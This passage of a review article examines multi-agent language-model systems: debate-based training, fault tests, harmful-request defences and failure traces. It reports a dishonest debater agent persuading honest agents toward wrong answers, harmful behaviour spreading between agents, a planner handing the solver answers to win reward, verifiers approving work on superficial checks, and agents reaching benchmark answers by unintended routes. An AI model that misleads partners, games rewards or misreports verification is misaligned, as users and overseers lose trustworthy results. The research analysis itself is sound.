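The simplest way to make a solver consistent is to give it the solution, so the planner began to write out detailed solutions, often including the final answer, and the solver began to check them. A sentence about going through the solution to make sure it is correct became 30 times as common in the solver's output as with the ordinary reward. Wan and colleagues conclude that meta-thinking can also emerge in the low-level agent.

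The reversal shows that the reward can override the roles in the prompts. But the count covers only announcements of checking, and a solver could announce a check and then approve whatever the planner wrote. To find out whether the solver had learned to check, the researchers would have to give it flawed solutions and count the errors it found.

Model size also affected what the planner learned. In another experiment, the planner could divide the problem into parts, rewrite it or leave the solver to work alone. An 8-billion-parameter model learned to adapt its choice to the difficulty of the problem. A 1-billion-parameter model soon stopped helping at all, probably because that was the easiest way to avoid penalties for bad formatting.

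A version with several turns, in which the planner can react to the solver's work, was fragile. In the best-documented run, accuracy rose from about 55 to 70 percent on the training problems and by an average of about five points on the seven tests. With other limits on the number and length of turns, the agents repeated themselves endlessly or produced empty messages.

### Training on the results of debates

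Subramaniam, Du and colleagues (2025) used debates to produce training data in *Multiagent Finetuning*. Three copies of a model debated each question, and the researchers treated the majority's final answer as correct without consulting an answer key. The researchers then fine-tuned several copies, adjusting their weights to make them reproduce chosen texts.

Three copies became generators, and each was trained on its own first answers that matched the final majority. Three others became critics and were trained on debates in which they had ended on the majority's answer. In some of these debates the agent corrected a wrong answer, and in others it kept a right one. In the test, the generators answered first and the critics took over for the rest of the debate.

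The researchers also fine-tuned a single model on answers from the debates. They tested it alone and in a debate with copies of itself. The models date from before 2025, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. The table gives accuracy in percent on the three easiest of the five levels of MATH.

| Model | Untrained, alone | Trained, alone | Untrained, in debate | Trained single model, debating its copies | Separately trained generators and critics |
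|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 46.8 | 48.9 | 55.7 | 56.8 | 60.6 |
| Phi-3 | 45.6 | 50.2 | 53.4 | 56.8 | 58.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 16.6 | 17.2 | 18.2 | 19.2 | 22.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 46.8 | 48.8 | 51.6 | 52.4 | 57.4 |

The trained model kept some of the benefit when it worked alone. It beat the untrained model in 11 of 12 combinations of model and task, and Mistral improved from 35.6 to 51.2 percent on school mathematics problems. On MATH, however, the gains were between 0.6 and 4.6 points, with standard errors of about two points, and the trained model alone always did worse than a group of untrained models debating.

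It is also unclear whether the debates were necessary. An older method called STaR trains a single model on its own answers after comparing them with an answer key. In seven of nine comparisons, it produced a more accurate model than training on debate answers, though it had the advantage of the key and several rounds of training. A fairer control would train a model on the majority vote of independent answers and then test it alone. Subramaniam and colleagues trained a version of this control, but tested it only with another vote at the end.

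Their evidence is stronger for groups that continue to debate after training. Separately trained agents beat copies of one trained model by 2 to 5 points on MATH, and leaving out the trained critics lowered accuracy by 2 to 10 points. Over five rounds of fine-tuning, the Phi-3 group improved from 58.8 to 66.0 percent, while a single fine-tuned model peaked after one round and then declined. The researchers attribute this to the agents' answers staying different, because each agent trains only on its own texts. The method thus seems to produce better critics of other agents' work, but it requires training and running six models.

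### One model in place of the group

In *Debate, Train, Evolve*, Srivastava, Bi and colleagues (2025) aimed to replace a group of debating agents with one trained model. Their debate prompt requires each agent to say why its own answer might be wrong and to name a flaw in two others. An agent that changes its answer must also add a new step of reasoning. On GSM-Plus, a harder variant of GSM8K, this prompt cut the rate at which agents adopted a wrong answer without new reasoning from 0.28 to 0.13. Part of that reduction follows from how the rate is defined, since the prompt requires new reasoning with every change.

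After the debates, one model trains by reinforcement learning on the same questions. It earns 2 points for matching the group's final answer and up to half a point each for correct formatting and brevity. All six Qwen and Llama models in the study then did better alone on GSM-Plus than before training. Their accuracy rose by 8.9 points on average and was 2.4 points higher than that of three-agent debate. On GSM8K, the average gain was 3.1 points, but Qwen2.5-7B lost 2.4.

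This is the most direct evidence that training on a group's answers can improve a model that later works alone. But the main comparisons are only with the original model and the debating group, not with a model trained without debate. Another result in the paper suggests that the discussion may not have been essential. Three Qwen models scored 2 to 7 points higher when trained on all the questions than when trained only on those that had led to a debate. The agents had agreed on the additional questions from the start, so those answers came from independent attempts. The full set was also larger, which may explain some of the difference.

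The training also doesn't specifically teach the model to check its work. Srivastava and colleagues remove the debate from the training texts and keep the reasoning and the final answer. The reward for brevity may discourage visible checking, since it falls from 0.18 points for a 120-token answer to 0.07 for a 240-token one. A second round of training brought little improvement, and some models lost accuracy.

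In *MAPoRL*, Park, Han and Guo (2025) instead train several models together to collaborate. The models answer separately and then discuss the question over several turns. A verifier scores the final answer and the discussion, with extra credit for correcting mistakes and persuading others, and the models learn from this score. Park and colleagues report that training models individually was not enough to make them collaborate well, while training them together improved the group's performance. This comparison doesn't establish whether a model trained this way reasons better by itself.

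### Debate-like exchanges within one model

Reinforcement learning may also produce something like a debate within a model that has never worked in a group. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) compared DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two 2025 models that write out long reasoning before they answer, with ordinary models of the same size on 8,262 problems.

Gemini 2.5 Pro searched the reasoning for four kinds of exchange: a question followed by an answer, a change of perspective, a conflict between perspectives and a reconciliation. For the same problem and length of text, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was 35 percentage points more likely than that of its ordinary counterpart to contain a question and answer, 21 points more likely to contain a change of perspective and 19 points more likely to contain a reconciliation. In one chemistry problem, DeepSeek-R1's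 reasoning included an objection that the molecule was not benzene, while the ordinary model did not correct itself and gave a wrong answer.

Gemini also estimated how many "voices" took part and described their personalities. To check this method, Kim, Lai and colleagues removed the speakers' names from transcripts of human debates. Gemini attributed 82 percent of the words to the right person when there were two speakers and 69 percent when there were four. Because those transcripts had several speakers, the test doesn't establish whether Gemini would also find several voices in the notes of one person who keeps changing their mind.

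The researchers then directly strengthened one of these conversational habits in a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into thousands of components called features, and chose a feature that becomes active at expressions of surprise such as "Oh!". They added this feature to the model's internal activity at every token while it worked on 1,024 arithmetic puzzles. In each puzzle, the model had to combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, it could reach 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

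Adding the feature raised accuracy from 27.1 to 54.8 percent, while subtracting it lowered accuracy to 23.8 percent. Adding it also made all four kinds of exchange more common, along with checking results and abandoning failed approaches.

Strengthening the feature may have raised accuracy by making the model try more solutions, rather than through the debate-like style itself. Trying more solutions helps in a puzzle where it is easy to see whether an attempt has worked. Strengthening randomly chosen conversational features helped much less, with accuracy only about four points higher than with random non-conversational features. The researchers used a statistical model to divide the benefit into a direct effect and an indirect effect through checking and similar strategies, but that division rests on correlations, as does their finding that debate-like exchanges account for part of the reasoning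 models' lead over ordinary models.

A training experiment tests the effect of dialogue style more directly. Before reinforcement learning on the puzzles, the researchers fine-tuned some copies of small models on dialogues between characters and others on monologues, using the same problems and correct answers. After 40 steps of reinforcement learning, Qwen-2.5-3B scored about 38 percent with dialogues and 28 percent with monologues. After 150 steps, Llama-3.2-3B scored 40 percent with dialogues and 18 percent with monologues.

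Each model worked alone in the test, so the dialogue had a lasting effect on its learning. However, the dialogues may have differed from the monologues in more than form, such as by including more failed attempts. A Qwen model without this preparation also caught up eventually. Its reasoning contained more questions and conflicts as its accuracy rose, although its reward depended only on correct answers and formatting.

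### Unfamiliar tasks and self-knowledge

All of these studies report some transfer, but often to similar tasks. ReMA's mathematics tests included six sets from outside its training data, and Subramaniam and colleagues' agents trained on competition mathematics and improved at school mathematics. Park and colleagues report that their trained groups also improved in unfamiliar domains.

Srivastava and colleagues also tested the trained models individually on other benchmarks. After training on GSM8K, the six models gained an average of 5.1 points on GSM-Plus by the figures in the paper's table (its text gives 5.8), 2.5 on difficult science questions and 1.7 on CommonsenseQA, where the smallest model lost 2.2. These gains suggest that the models learned more than how to solve one type of problem, but any successful training might have produced them.

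Kim, Lai and colleagues tested models prepared with puzzle dialogues on a very different task, telling true political headlines from false ones. These models learned the new task faster than models without preparation, but they still had to train on it. The comparison did not include models prepared with monologues, so the benefit could come from preparation in general rather than from dialogue.

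The researchers scored answers, judgements and written reasoning, but none of them tested whether a model could report accurately on its own state.

ReMA could provide a more relevant test. Its planner gets more reward when the plan suits the solver, so it could learn which steps the solver can manage. In the multi-turn version, both agents share the same weights, so this would be knowledge of the model's own abilities. Researchers could ask the planner to predict which problems the solver will get right, then compare its predictions with those of another model that has seen the same record of successes and failures.

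## Tests with faulty agents and hostile inputs

In most experiments so far, every agent was trying to give a good answer. In real use, a group may include an agent that is broken, badly prompted or dishonest, and users may make harmful requests. Researchers test these cases by introducing a known fault or a harmful request and measuring how much worse the group does.

### What to compare

A fault test needs to compare the faulty group with the same group before the fault and with a single healthy agent. Suppose one agent answers 70 percent of questions correctly and a group of five answers 80 percent. If one faulty member lowers the group's score to 74 percent, the group is still better than the single agent, but at 60 percent it is worse. A larger group is also more likely to contain a faulty member. If each agent has a 5 percent chance of being faulty, a group of five has at least one faulty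 member 23 percent of the time.

Part of the loss in accuracy occurs simply because the faulty agent casts a wrong vote. Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack*, calculate this for three agents that are each right with probability 0.8, whose majority is right with probability 0.896. If one agent always votes for a wrong answer, both of the others have to be right, which happens with probability 0.64. The group's accuracy therefore falls by 25.6 percentage points even if the faulty agent influences nobody. Researchers need to record how the healthy agents' answers change as well as how the group's answer changes.

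### A faulty agent in six systems

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, put one faulty agent at a time into six existing systems. They either rewrote the agent's role prompt so that the agent would make hard-to-notice mistakes, or used software to insert errors into its messages, by default into a fifth of the lines or sentences. The other agents didn't know about the fault.

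The six systems represent three arrangements, with two systems each:

- Linear: each agent passes its work to the next, for example from a programmer to a tester.
- Flat: the agents exchange messages as equals.
- Hierarchical: some agents discuss the problem, and an agent above them has the last word.

The hierarchical arrangement covers more than supervisor-worker systems. One of its two systems is the debate with an affirmative agent, a negative agent and a judge. The other, AgentVerse, has four agents, including a planner, a solver and a critic. The experiment therefore does not compare debate with supervision.

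The tasks were to write short programs, solve arithmetic problems with a hidden trap, translate ambiguous sentences and judge which of two answers is better. The table gives average scores out of 100 for two older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o.

| Arrangement | GPT-3.5, no fault | GPT-3.5, faulty prompt | GPT-3.5, altered messages | GPT-4o, no fault | GPT-4o, faulty prompt | GPT-4o, altered messages |
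|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 48.0 | 21.7 | 31.7 | 60.5 | – | – |
| Linear | 55.6 | 38.2 | 38.3 | 67.2 | 30.1 | 44.1 |
| Flat | 54.4 | 43.9 | 40.3 | 67.5 | 56.9 | 60.5 |
| Hierarchical | 53.0 | 46.6 | 48.1 | 67.8 | 60.8 | 64.0 |

With a faulty member, the linear systems lost an average of 23.7 points, the flat ones 10.5 and the hierarchical ones 5.5. The paper's abstract gives these figures as percentages, but they are points on the 100-point scale. The hierarchical systems still did about as well as one healthy agent, while the linear systems did much worse. Every arrangement beat a single faulty agent, but that is a weak test because a lone faulty agent has no healthy partner to correct it.

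Huang and colleagues credit the higher-level agent, which sees several versions of an answer from agents doing the same job. Having several versions may matter more than having a hierarchy. In a linear system, only one agent writes the program, so the tester has no other version to compare it with.

The two hierarchical systems also differed widely in how much their scores fell when the software altered one agent's messages. With GPT-3.5 agents writing programs, the score for the debate with a judge fell 8.5 points, from 62.2 to 53.7. AgentVerse's score fell 23.2 points, from 72.6 to 49.4. The linear system MetaGPT lost the same amount, falling from 50.0 to 26.8.

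Another test used two groups of four agents that differed mainly in who could write to whom. On the arithmetic problems, the accuracy of a group with a leader and three workers fell from 36 percent to 30 percent with one kind of fault and 28 percent with the other. The accuracy of a group of equals fell from 28 percent to 20 and 16 percent. There were only 50 problems, so the leader's group lost one or two fewer correct answers than the group of equals. The evidence from Llama 3.1 70B is stronger, because its hierarchical systems lost 9 and 21 points while the others lost between 35 and 62.

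### Errors that other agents notice

Faulty agents reduced performance most in programming, by an average of 22.6 points, compared with 9.9 in arithmetic, 5.4 in judging answers and 4.7 in translation. One wrong line can stop a program from working, while a translation with a poor phrase in it still scores almost the same.

Programming scores also depended on the kind of error inserted. The six GPT-3.5 systems averaged 64.7 without faults, 47.8 with syntax errors, and 39.2 with semantic errors, where the code was well formed but did the wrong thing. Self-collaboration, a linear system, scored 76.2 without errors, 75.6 with syntax errors, and 40.9 with semantic errors. It runs its programs through a compiler, which rejects code with syntax errors even if no agent notices them.

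Some groups improved when they had a faulty member. In one programming example, the software inserted an error just below a mistake the programmer had already made. The other agent spotted the new error and asked for a correction, and the programmer fixed both. The second agent could prompt a useful check, but did so only once the code looked obviously wrong. If the code had a comment saying that an error had already been fixed, agents could also miss that error when they would otherwise have found it.

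Huang and colleagues tried two remedies. They instructed every agent to question the work it receives (the "challenger"), and they added an agent that reads every message and corrects it before delivery (the "inspector"). In Self-collaboration, a faulty prompt had cut the programming score from 76.2 to 43.3. The challenger raised it to 70.7, the inspector to 74.4 and both together to 75.0. Neither remedy lowered the score by more than two points when there was no fault.

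These remedies show that the agents could recognise many of the errors once instructed to look for them. But the experiment did not test a faulty inspector, which could do more damage than any worker because it could rewrite every message.

In the tests that included faults at the top of a group, those faults did more harm than faults lower down. MetaGPT scored 26.8 in programming with a faulty programmer and 22.0 with a faulty product manager, who gives the programmer its task. In AgentVerse, accuracy in arithmetic fell to 16 percent when only the solver had a faulty prompt, to 14 percent when the solver and critic did, and to 2 percent when the solver and planner did. With altered messages instead of faulty prompts, the difference between the critic and the planner was much smaller (14 percent with the critic and 12 percent with the planner).

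### One dishonest debater

Amayuelas and colleagues tested an agent that argued for a particular wrong answer, whereas the faulty agents in those systems only made mistakes. Three copies of one model answered a question separately, revised their answers twice and then voted. The researchers instructed one copy, the adversary, to defend a wrong answer and convince the other two. The test used 100 questions each from MMLU, TruthfulQA (a set about common misconceptions), medical entrance exams and Supreme Court cases, with five runs.

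The table gives accuracy on MMLU in percent. The models date from 2024 or earlier.

| Model | Honest agents, first answer | Honest agents, last answer | Vote on first answers | Vote on last answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.0 | 83.5 | 81.0 | 75.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 61.6 | 33.5 | 55.6 | 26.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 54.6 | 27.4 | 44.2 | 18.8 |
| Qwen 1.5 14B | 64.6 | 44.7 | 59.0 | 35.8 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 61.4 | 53.2 | 55.0 | 46.4 |

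In all 20 combinations of model and benchmark, the final vote was less accurate than one honest agent answering alone. Losing one vote to the adversary explains some of this, but the adversary also persuaded honest agents to change their answers. On MMLU, the accuracy of GPT-3.5's honest agents fell 28 points during the debate.

The adversary was often outnumbered, so conformity to a majority is not a good explanation. With Llama on the Supreme Court questions, the adversary's first answer was right only 0.4 percent of the time, so a correct first vote generally meant that both honest agents were right. The first vote was correct on 33.4 percent of the questions and the last on only 19.0 percent. In many of these debates, the adversary must have prevailed over two agents that had started with the right answer.

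GPT-4o's honest agents resisted much better, and on two benchmarks the group's vote became more accurate during the debate. But their adversary also followed its instructions less consistently. On MMLU, it gave the right answer 33 percent of the time at first and 16 percent at the end, so much of the six-point drop in the vote's accuracy there may come from the adversary sticking more closely to its assigned answer. On the medical questions, however, the honest agents themselves lost about seven points.

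When Amayuelas and colleagues extended the TruthfulQA debates to as many as nine rounds, agents that had adopted the wrong answer did not return to the right one. Larger groups were more accurate, as expected under majority voting. If each agent is right with probability 0.8, replacing one with an agent that always votes wrong lowers the majority's accuracy by 26 points in a group of three, but by 12 in a group of five. Accuracy still fell from round to round in groups of up to six. Warning the models that some agents might be trying to mislead the others helped most of them, but not all.

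The adversary did more damage when it used only its most convincing arguments. GPT-3.5's vote on TruthfulQA then fell by 32.4 points during the debate instead of 25.6, and GPT-4o's fell by 5.0 points instead of rising by 2.6. No test used an adversary that repeated its answer without giving reasons, so it is unknown how much of the damage its arguments caused.

A judge doesn't necessarily solve the problem. According to Wynn and colleagues, Agarwal and Khanna (2025) had one agent state a true answer calmly and another argue for a false one with confidence and emotion. The judge model often chose the false answer with high confidence. In Huang and colleagues' debates with a judge, the faulty debater did far less damage, possibly because it was only making mistakes and not trying to win.

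### Misled by honest partners

A group can also mislead a good model unintentionally. In Wynn and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o-mini alone scored 82.6 percent on MMLU. When it debated with two copies of a weaker model, the group scored 58.8 or 68.0 percent, depending on the weaker model. Most of this gap already existed in the vote on the first answers, where two weak agents can outvote a strong one. A single weak member did little harm. When two GPT-4o-mini agents debated with one weaker partner, the group scored about 81 percent.

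The damage can be greater when the protocol makes one agent defend a false position. In Chen and colleagues' competitive debates, four of the six model pairs had F2 scores 14 to 45 points lower than the better model in the pair had alone.

Huang and colleagues cite *Agent Smith* (2024), which showed that harmful behaviour can spread between agents through their messages and stored memories, a risk that doesn't arise when a model works alone.

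### Harmful requests

The usual measure for harmful requests is the attack success rate, the share of them for which the system provides the harmful content. A system that refuses everything has a rate of zero, so the rate means little without the share of harmless requests that the system refuses. For example, a system that helps with 5 of 100 harmful requests and refuses 40 of 100 harmless ones has a lower attack success rate than a system that helps with 10 harmful requests and refuses 3 harmless ones, but it would be of little use to most people.

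Adding agents can reduce the share of harmful responses missed but increase the share of harmless ones blocked. Suppose any of three agents can block a response, and each independently misses 20 percent of harmful responses and blocks 5 percent of harmless ones. Together they miss 0.8 percent of harmful responses and block 14 percent of harmless ones. The reduction in misses will be smaller if the agents share weights.

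Chern and colleagues (2024) tested debate as a defence and reported that a model manipulated into producing harmful text produced less of it after debating with an unmanipulated one. *AutoDefense* (Zeng and colleagues, 2024) divides the checking of a response among agents with different roles, which decide together whether it is harmful. Both studies used models that are now old. In both, an agent that the attack did not reach can make the correction, so attacks can succeed less often without the manipulated model examining itself.

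In *Trustworthy AI Through Dual-Role Reasoning* (2025), Li-Chen, Lobo-Santos and colleagues had one model draft an answer as a helpful assistant and then, within the same response, write the final version as a critical evaluator. They cite Tsui (2025), who found that models often miss errors in their own output that they detect in text from elsewhere. Changing roles might help a model read its own draft as if someone else had written it.

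They compared evaluators that used ethical, legal or psychological principles with simple reflection, which has the same two roles but no principles. Six models responded to 480 harmful requests, 30 in each of 16 categories, and GPT-5 classified the responses. One researcher checked 100 of the responses and found GPT-5's labels consistent with their own. The table gives the attack success rate of the final answers, in percent.

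| Model | Ethical | Legal | Psychological | Simple reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 9.1 | 13.2 | 14.1 | 25.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 18.0 | 20.7 | 24.7 | 28.4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 27.7 | 27.7 | 29.2 | 36.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 20.8 | 15.7 | 20.5 | 29.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 16.0 | 19.3 | 19.2 | 36.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 20.1 | 30.8 | 34.1 | 52.3 |

Li-Chen and colleagues report that the principles lowered the attack success rate by 15 to 25 points compared with simple reflection. The 18 reductions in their figures range from 4 to 32 points and average about 14, and only 6 of them are in the stated range.

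The table also leaves out responses in which the model ignored the two-role format, most of which were refusals. GPT-4o mini ignored the format for 22 percent of requests with the ethical evaluator and 32 percent with simple reflection. Counting all 480 responses shrinks the gap between the two methods from 32 to 20 points. The principles still helped every model, but the headline figure overstates the benefit.

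The larger reductions from draft to final answer are misleading. With the ethical evaluator, DeepSeek's attack success rate fell from 73.1 percent in drafts to 9.1 percent in final answers. But with simple reflection, only 31.7 percent of drafts were harmful, so the ethical prompt apparently made the drafts worse before the evaluator improved them. The experiment had no baseline with an ordinary prompt and a single role, so it doesn't establish how much safer the method makes a model. The response also includes the harmful draft, so the method protects users only if the harness removes that draft.

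The experiment also did not measure how many harmless requests the models refused. The closest evidence comes from BBQ, a benchmark that tests for social bias. One question describes an engineer at a technology company and an unemployed neighbour, and asks which of them works as a developer. The draft chose the engineer, but the psychological evaluator changed the answer to "cannot be determined". Such changes cut Gemma 27B's accuracy on BBQ from 90.0 to 83.9 percent, although the same evaluator raised its accuracy on TruthfulQA from 67.1 to 73.2 percent. Greater safety did not always mean excessive caution, since the ethical evaluator lowered no model's accuracy on BBQ by more than a percentage point.

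The second role is a form of self-checking and does not establish introspection. Li-Chen and colleagues warn that a written critique may not reflect the computation that produced the answer.

### Faults that each setup tolerates

A debate can tolerate a member that makes mistakes if the others work out their own answers and can check its reasoning. It is much less reliable when a member argues persistently for a false answer, particularly among weaker models. In a vote without discussion, the dishonest agent would still vote for the wrong answer, but its arguments couldn't sway the others.

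A supervisor-worker architecture can tolerate a faulty worker if another worker does the same job, or if the supervisor can check the work without relying on the worker's report, for example by running its code. This is consistent with Kim and colleagues' estimate that errors grew least under a supervisor. If each part of a task has only one worker, the protection of a second worker is lost. A faulty planner or supervisor can mislead every non-faulty worker.

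There is much less evidence for theory-of-mind setups. In the cooking game by Cross and colleagues, an agent with a module for modelling its partner did better than one without it when the partner didn't help. That partner was openly unhelpful from the start. A module that predicts a partner from its past behaviour could fail if the partner cooperates at first and stops when its help matters most.

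## Records of multi-agent systems in use

In a fault test, researchers choose the fault in advance, but records of systems in use can also reveal failures that nobody planned. These records may cover tasks with hundreds of steps, searches that return poor sources and tools that stop responding.

Records of multi-agent systems in use usually lack a comparison group. Suppose a company's multi-agent system answers 60 percent of its questions well and its single agent 75 percent. If users send their hardest questions to the multi-agent system, it may still be the better of the two. Independent measurement is also rare, because the company that runs a system usually decides what counts as success and which results to publish.

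### Anthropic's research system

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a feature of Claude, the company's language model, that researches questions on the web and in users' documents. A lead agent makes a plan and saves it outside its message history, in case the history grows too long and the harness truncates it. It then gives parts of the question to workers, typically three to five, which search at the same time. When they report back, the lead agent either orders more research or writes up the findings, and another agent adds the citations.

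On an internal evaluation, a group of agents with Claude Opus 4 as the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as the workers outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2 percent. One task was to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The group divided the task among its workers and found the answers, while the single agent searched step by step and failed.

Anthropic ran this evaluation itself and published neither the questions nor the two scores. A gain of 90.2 percent could mean a rise from 10 to 19 percent or from 50 to 95 percent. Newer models have since replaced both models tested.

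Anthropic reports that a single agent typically uses about 4 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many. The company writes that multi-agent systems work mainly because they help spend enough tokens on the problem. It bases this on results from BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web. Token use alone explained 80 percent of the variance in performance on that test, while token use, the number of tool calls and the choice of model together explained 95 percent.

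These percentages describe how closely performance on BrowseComp followed token use. The gain was measured on a different test, the internal evaluation, so the 80 percent figure does not apply to it. Anthropic reports no comparison at equal computation, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from extra tokens.

Anthropic says that multi-agent systems are a poor fit for tasks in which all agents need the same context or depend heavily on one another's work. It puts most coding tasks in this group because they have fewer parts that can run in parallel than research does. In controlled comparisons, Kim, Gu and colleagues similarly found that a supervisor improved results on separable financial questions but worsened them in a game where each step depended on the last.

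### Problems found during development

Early versions of the lead agent sometimes started 50 workers for a simple question. They also gave workers instructions that were too short. When told only to research the semiconductor shortage, one worker looked into the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains. The engineers changed the lead agent's prompt so that the agent gave each worker an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and clear limits to its task. They also told the agent how many workers to use for easy and hard questions.

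The lead agent waits for all the workers to finish searching, so a worker that has misread its instructions cannot be corrected until then.

Human testers found problems that the agents had missed, such as early agents' preference for web pages designed to rank highly in search engines over more authoritative sources like academic papers. When users complained that agents had overlooked obvious information, the engineers could not tell whether the cause was a bad search query, a poor source or a broken tool. They could diagnose these failures systematically only after they began recording each step the agents took.

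Given a prompt and a description of what had gone wrong, Claude could often explain the failure and suggest a better prompt. Anthropic also built an agent that tried a faulty tool dozens of times and rewrote its description. Later agents using the new description finished their tasks in 40 percent less time. Neither task required introspection, because another model could have examined the same prompt and test results.

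### Anthropic's later accounts

According to Anthropic's January 2026 article *When to use multi-agent systems (and when not to)*, multi-agent systems typically use 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent on equivalent tasks. Some teams spent months building elaborate systems, then found that a single agent with a better prompt did equally well. In one experiment, separate agents planned, wrote, tested and reviewed software, and used more tokens on coordination than on the work itself.

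Anthropic recommends using several agents in three situations: when information from one part of a task would clutter the prompt for another, when parts can run in parallel, and when agents need different tools or instructions. It also recommends adding an agent that only checks finished work. This agent can run a program's tests without knowing why the programmer wrote it that way, so there is little information to lose in the handover.

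Verifier agents often approve work after seeing only one or two tests pass, which Anthropic calls the "early victory problem". It advises requiring the complete set of tests and having the verifier try inputs that should fail. It also says that stronger lead models, such as Claude Opus 4.5, can increasingly judge workers' output without a separate verifier. Anthropic gives no error rates with or without a separate verifier, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

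In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a document about the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic reports BrowseComp scores of 83.73 percent for the best single-agent setup and 86.57 percent for a multi-agent one. This gain of 2.8 points is much smaller than the earlier 90.2 percent gain, but the tests are different, and a single agent that already scores 84 percent leaves little room for improvement. Anthropic measured both scores itself and lowered them by about a quarter of a point after finding that the agents had reached a few more answers in unintended ways.

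### Failures in 1,642 traces

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) studies 1,642 traces, which are written records of what agents said and did during a task. The traces come from running seven existing multi-agent systems on benchmark tasks such as programming and mathematics, not from real users. They are still closer to practice than a fault test, because the tasks were long and the researchers did not plant the errors. The models, such as GPT-4o, are now old.

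Expert annotators first read 150 traces without a fixed list of failures to look for, and sorted the problems they found into 14 types. Several annotators then labelled the same traces separately, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions. Their agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of labels on which the annotators agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. For example, if two annotators agree on 94 percent of labels and would agree on 50 percent by chance, kappa is 0.88.

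A language model labelled the larger collection, and its agreement with the human annotators was lower, at 0.77. Even perfect agreement would only mean that the model and the annotators applied the definitions in the same way, not that a labelled failure caused the wrong result.

The 14 types fall into three categories:

- System design. Agents disregard the task or their role, repeat steps, lose earlier messages or don't recognise when to stop.
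- Misalignment between agents. They withhold information, ignore one another, fail to ask for clarification, restart the conversation, drift away from the task or act against their own stated reasoning.
- Task verification. Agents stop too early, check the result incompletely or not at all, or check it wrongly.

Missing or incomplete verification made up 8.2 percent of the failures and incorrect verification 9.1 percent, or 17.3 percent together. The individual types add up to about 44 percent for system design, 32 percent for misalignment and 24 percent for verification, although the paper gives inconsistent figures for these totals.

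The 17.3 percent is a share of labelled failures, and one trace can contain several. It doesn't measure the share of tasks that better checking would have saved. That share could be larger, since a good verifier would also catch errors that began as design or communication problems, or smaller, since the agents would still have to fix the errors it caught.

In one case, Cemri and colleagues found that agents approved a chess program after superficial checks, such as whether the code compiled, without checking that it followed the rules of chess. This resembles the early victory problem. An agent assigned to verify work may not check for what the user asked for.

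In another 13.2 percent of the failures, an agent's actions did not match its stated reasoning. This matters for claims about introspection because a convincing account of a plan may not describe even the agent's next step.

The traces also contain failures that a theory-of-mind setup is supposed to prevent. In one, an agent working with a phone application had information about the kind of username the application required but did not pass it to its supervisor, and the supervisor did not request it. Repeated login attempts then failed. Cemri and colleagues interpret such cases as a breakdown in theory of mind, because the agents did not recognise what information their partners needed. A fixed rule that agents report every tool's requirements could also have prevented the login failures.

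### What happened after changes to roles and structure

Cemri and colleagues also modified two of the systems. One of them, ChatDev, imitates a software company, with agents as executives, programmers and reviewers. In one version, the researchers rewrote the roles so that only the higher-ranking agent could end a discussion. In another, the agents revised the work until the chief technology officer agent confirmed that the programmers had dealt with every review comment, or until they reached a maximum number of cycles.

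In the other system, AG2, two agents solved mathematics problems together. The researchers first gave them a clearer prompt with a section on verification. They then tried a different structure, in which one agent solved the problem, another wrote and ran code, and only a third, the verifier, could end the discussion. The table gives success rates in percent.

| System, benchmark and model | Original | New prompts or roles | New structure |
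|---|---|---|---|
| ChatDev, ProgramDev, GPT-4o | 25.0 | 34.4 | 40.6 |
| ChatDev, HumanEval, GPT-4o | 89.6 | 90.3 | 91.5 |
| AG2, GSM-Plus, GPT-4 | 84.8 | 89.8 | 85.5 |
| AG2, GSM-Plus, GPT-4o | 84.3 | 89.0 | 88.8 |

The largest gain was on ProgramDev, a small set of requests for complete programs. The three rates match 8, 11 and 13 successes out of 32, so the new structure produced only five more working programs than the original, and ChatDev still failed on most of the tasks. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, the two improvements amount to about one and three more problems solved.

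With AG2, the new prompt raised accuracy by about five points for both models. The structure with a separate verifier did almost as well with GPT-4o but did not significantly improve accuracy with GPT-4. Changing the prompt, which was simpler, therefore worked at least as well here. Anthropic later observed something similar about teams that improved a single agent's prompt.

These experiments provide some evidence that clearer responsibility for checking can help. But the original systems did not get the same amount of computation, so extra attempts may explain some of ChatDev's gain with its new structure.

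### Failures that vary with the system

Some failures have little to do with reasoning, and longer debate would not fix them. *MASLab* (2025) examined error logs from AgentVerse running on Qwen2.5-14B. AgentVerse often produced no final answer because an agent had not followed the required format, for example when listing the agents it wanted to recruit. Such format errors made up 57 percent of the failures on the MATH benchmark and 53 percent on MMLU-Pro. The researchers chose this case because its results were unusually poor, so these shares are not typical.

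The shares of failures that Cemri and colleagues report may also not apply to agents working for different people or organisations. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that their categories come from systems whose agents share an orchestrator and a workspace. It lists three of their failure types that don't arise when each agent has its own private context: repeated steps, lost conversation history and conversation resets. Repeated steps were the most common type in the original traces, at 15.7 percent of failures. Agents in separate systems have other problems, such as never discovering that another agent has an ability they need.

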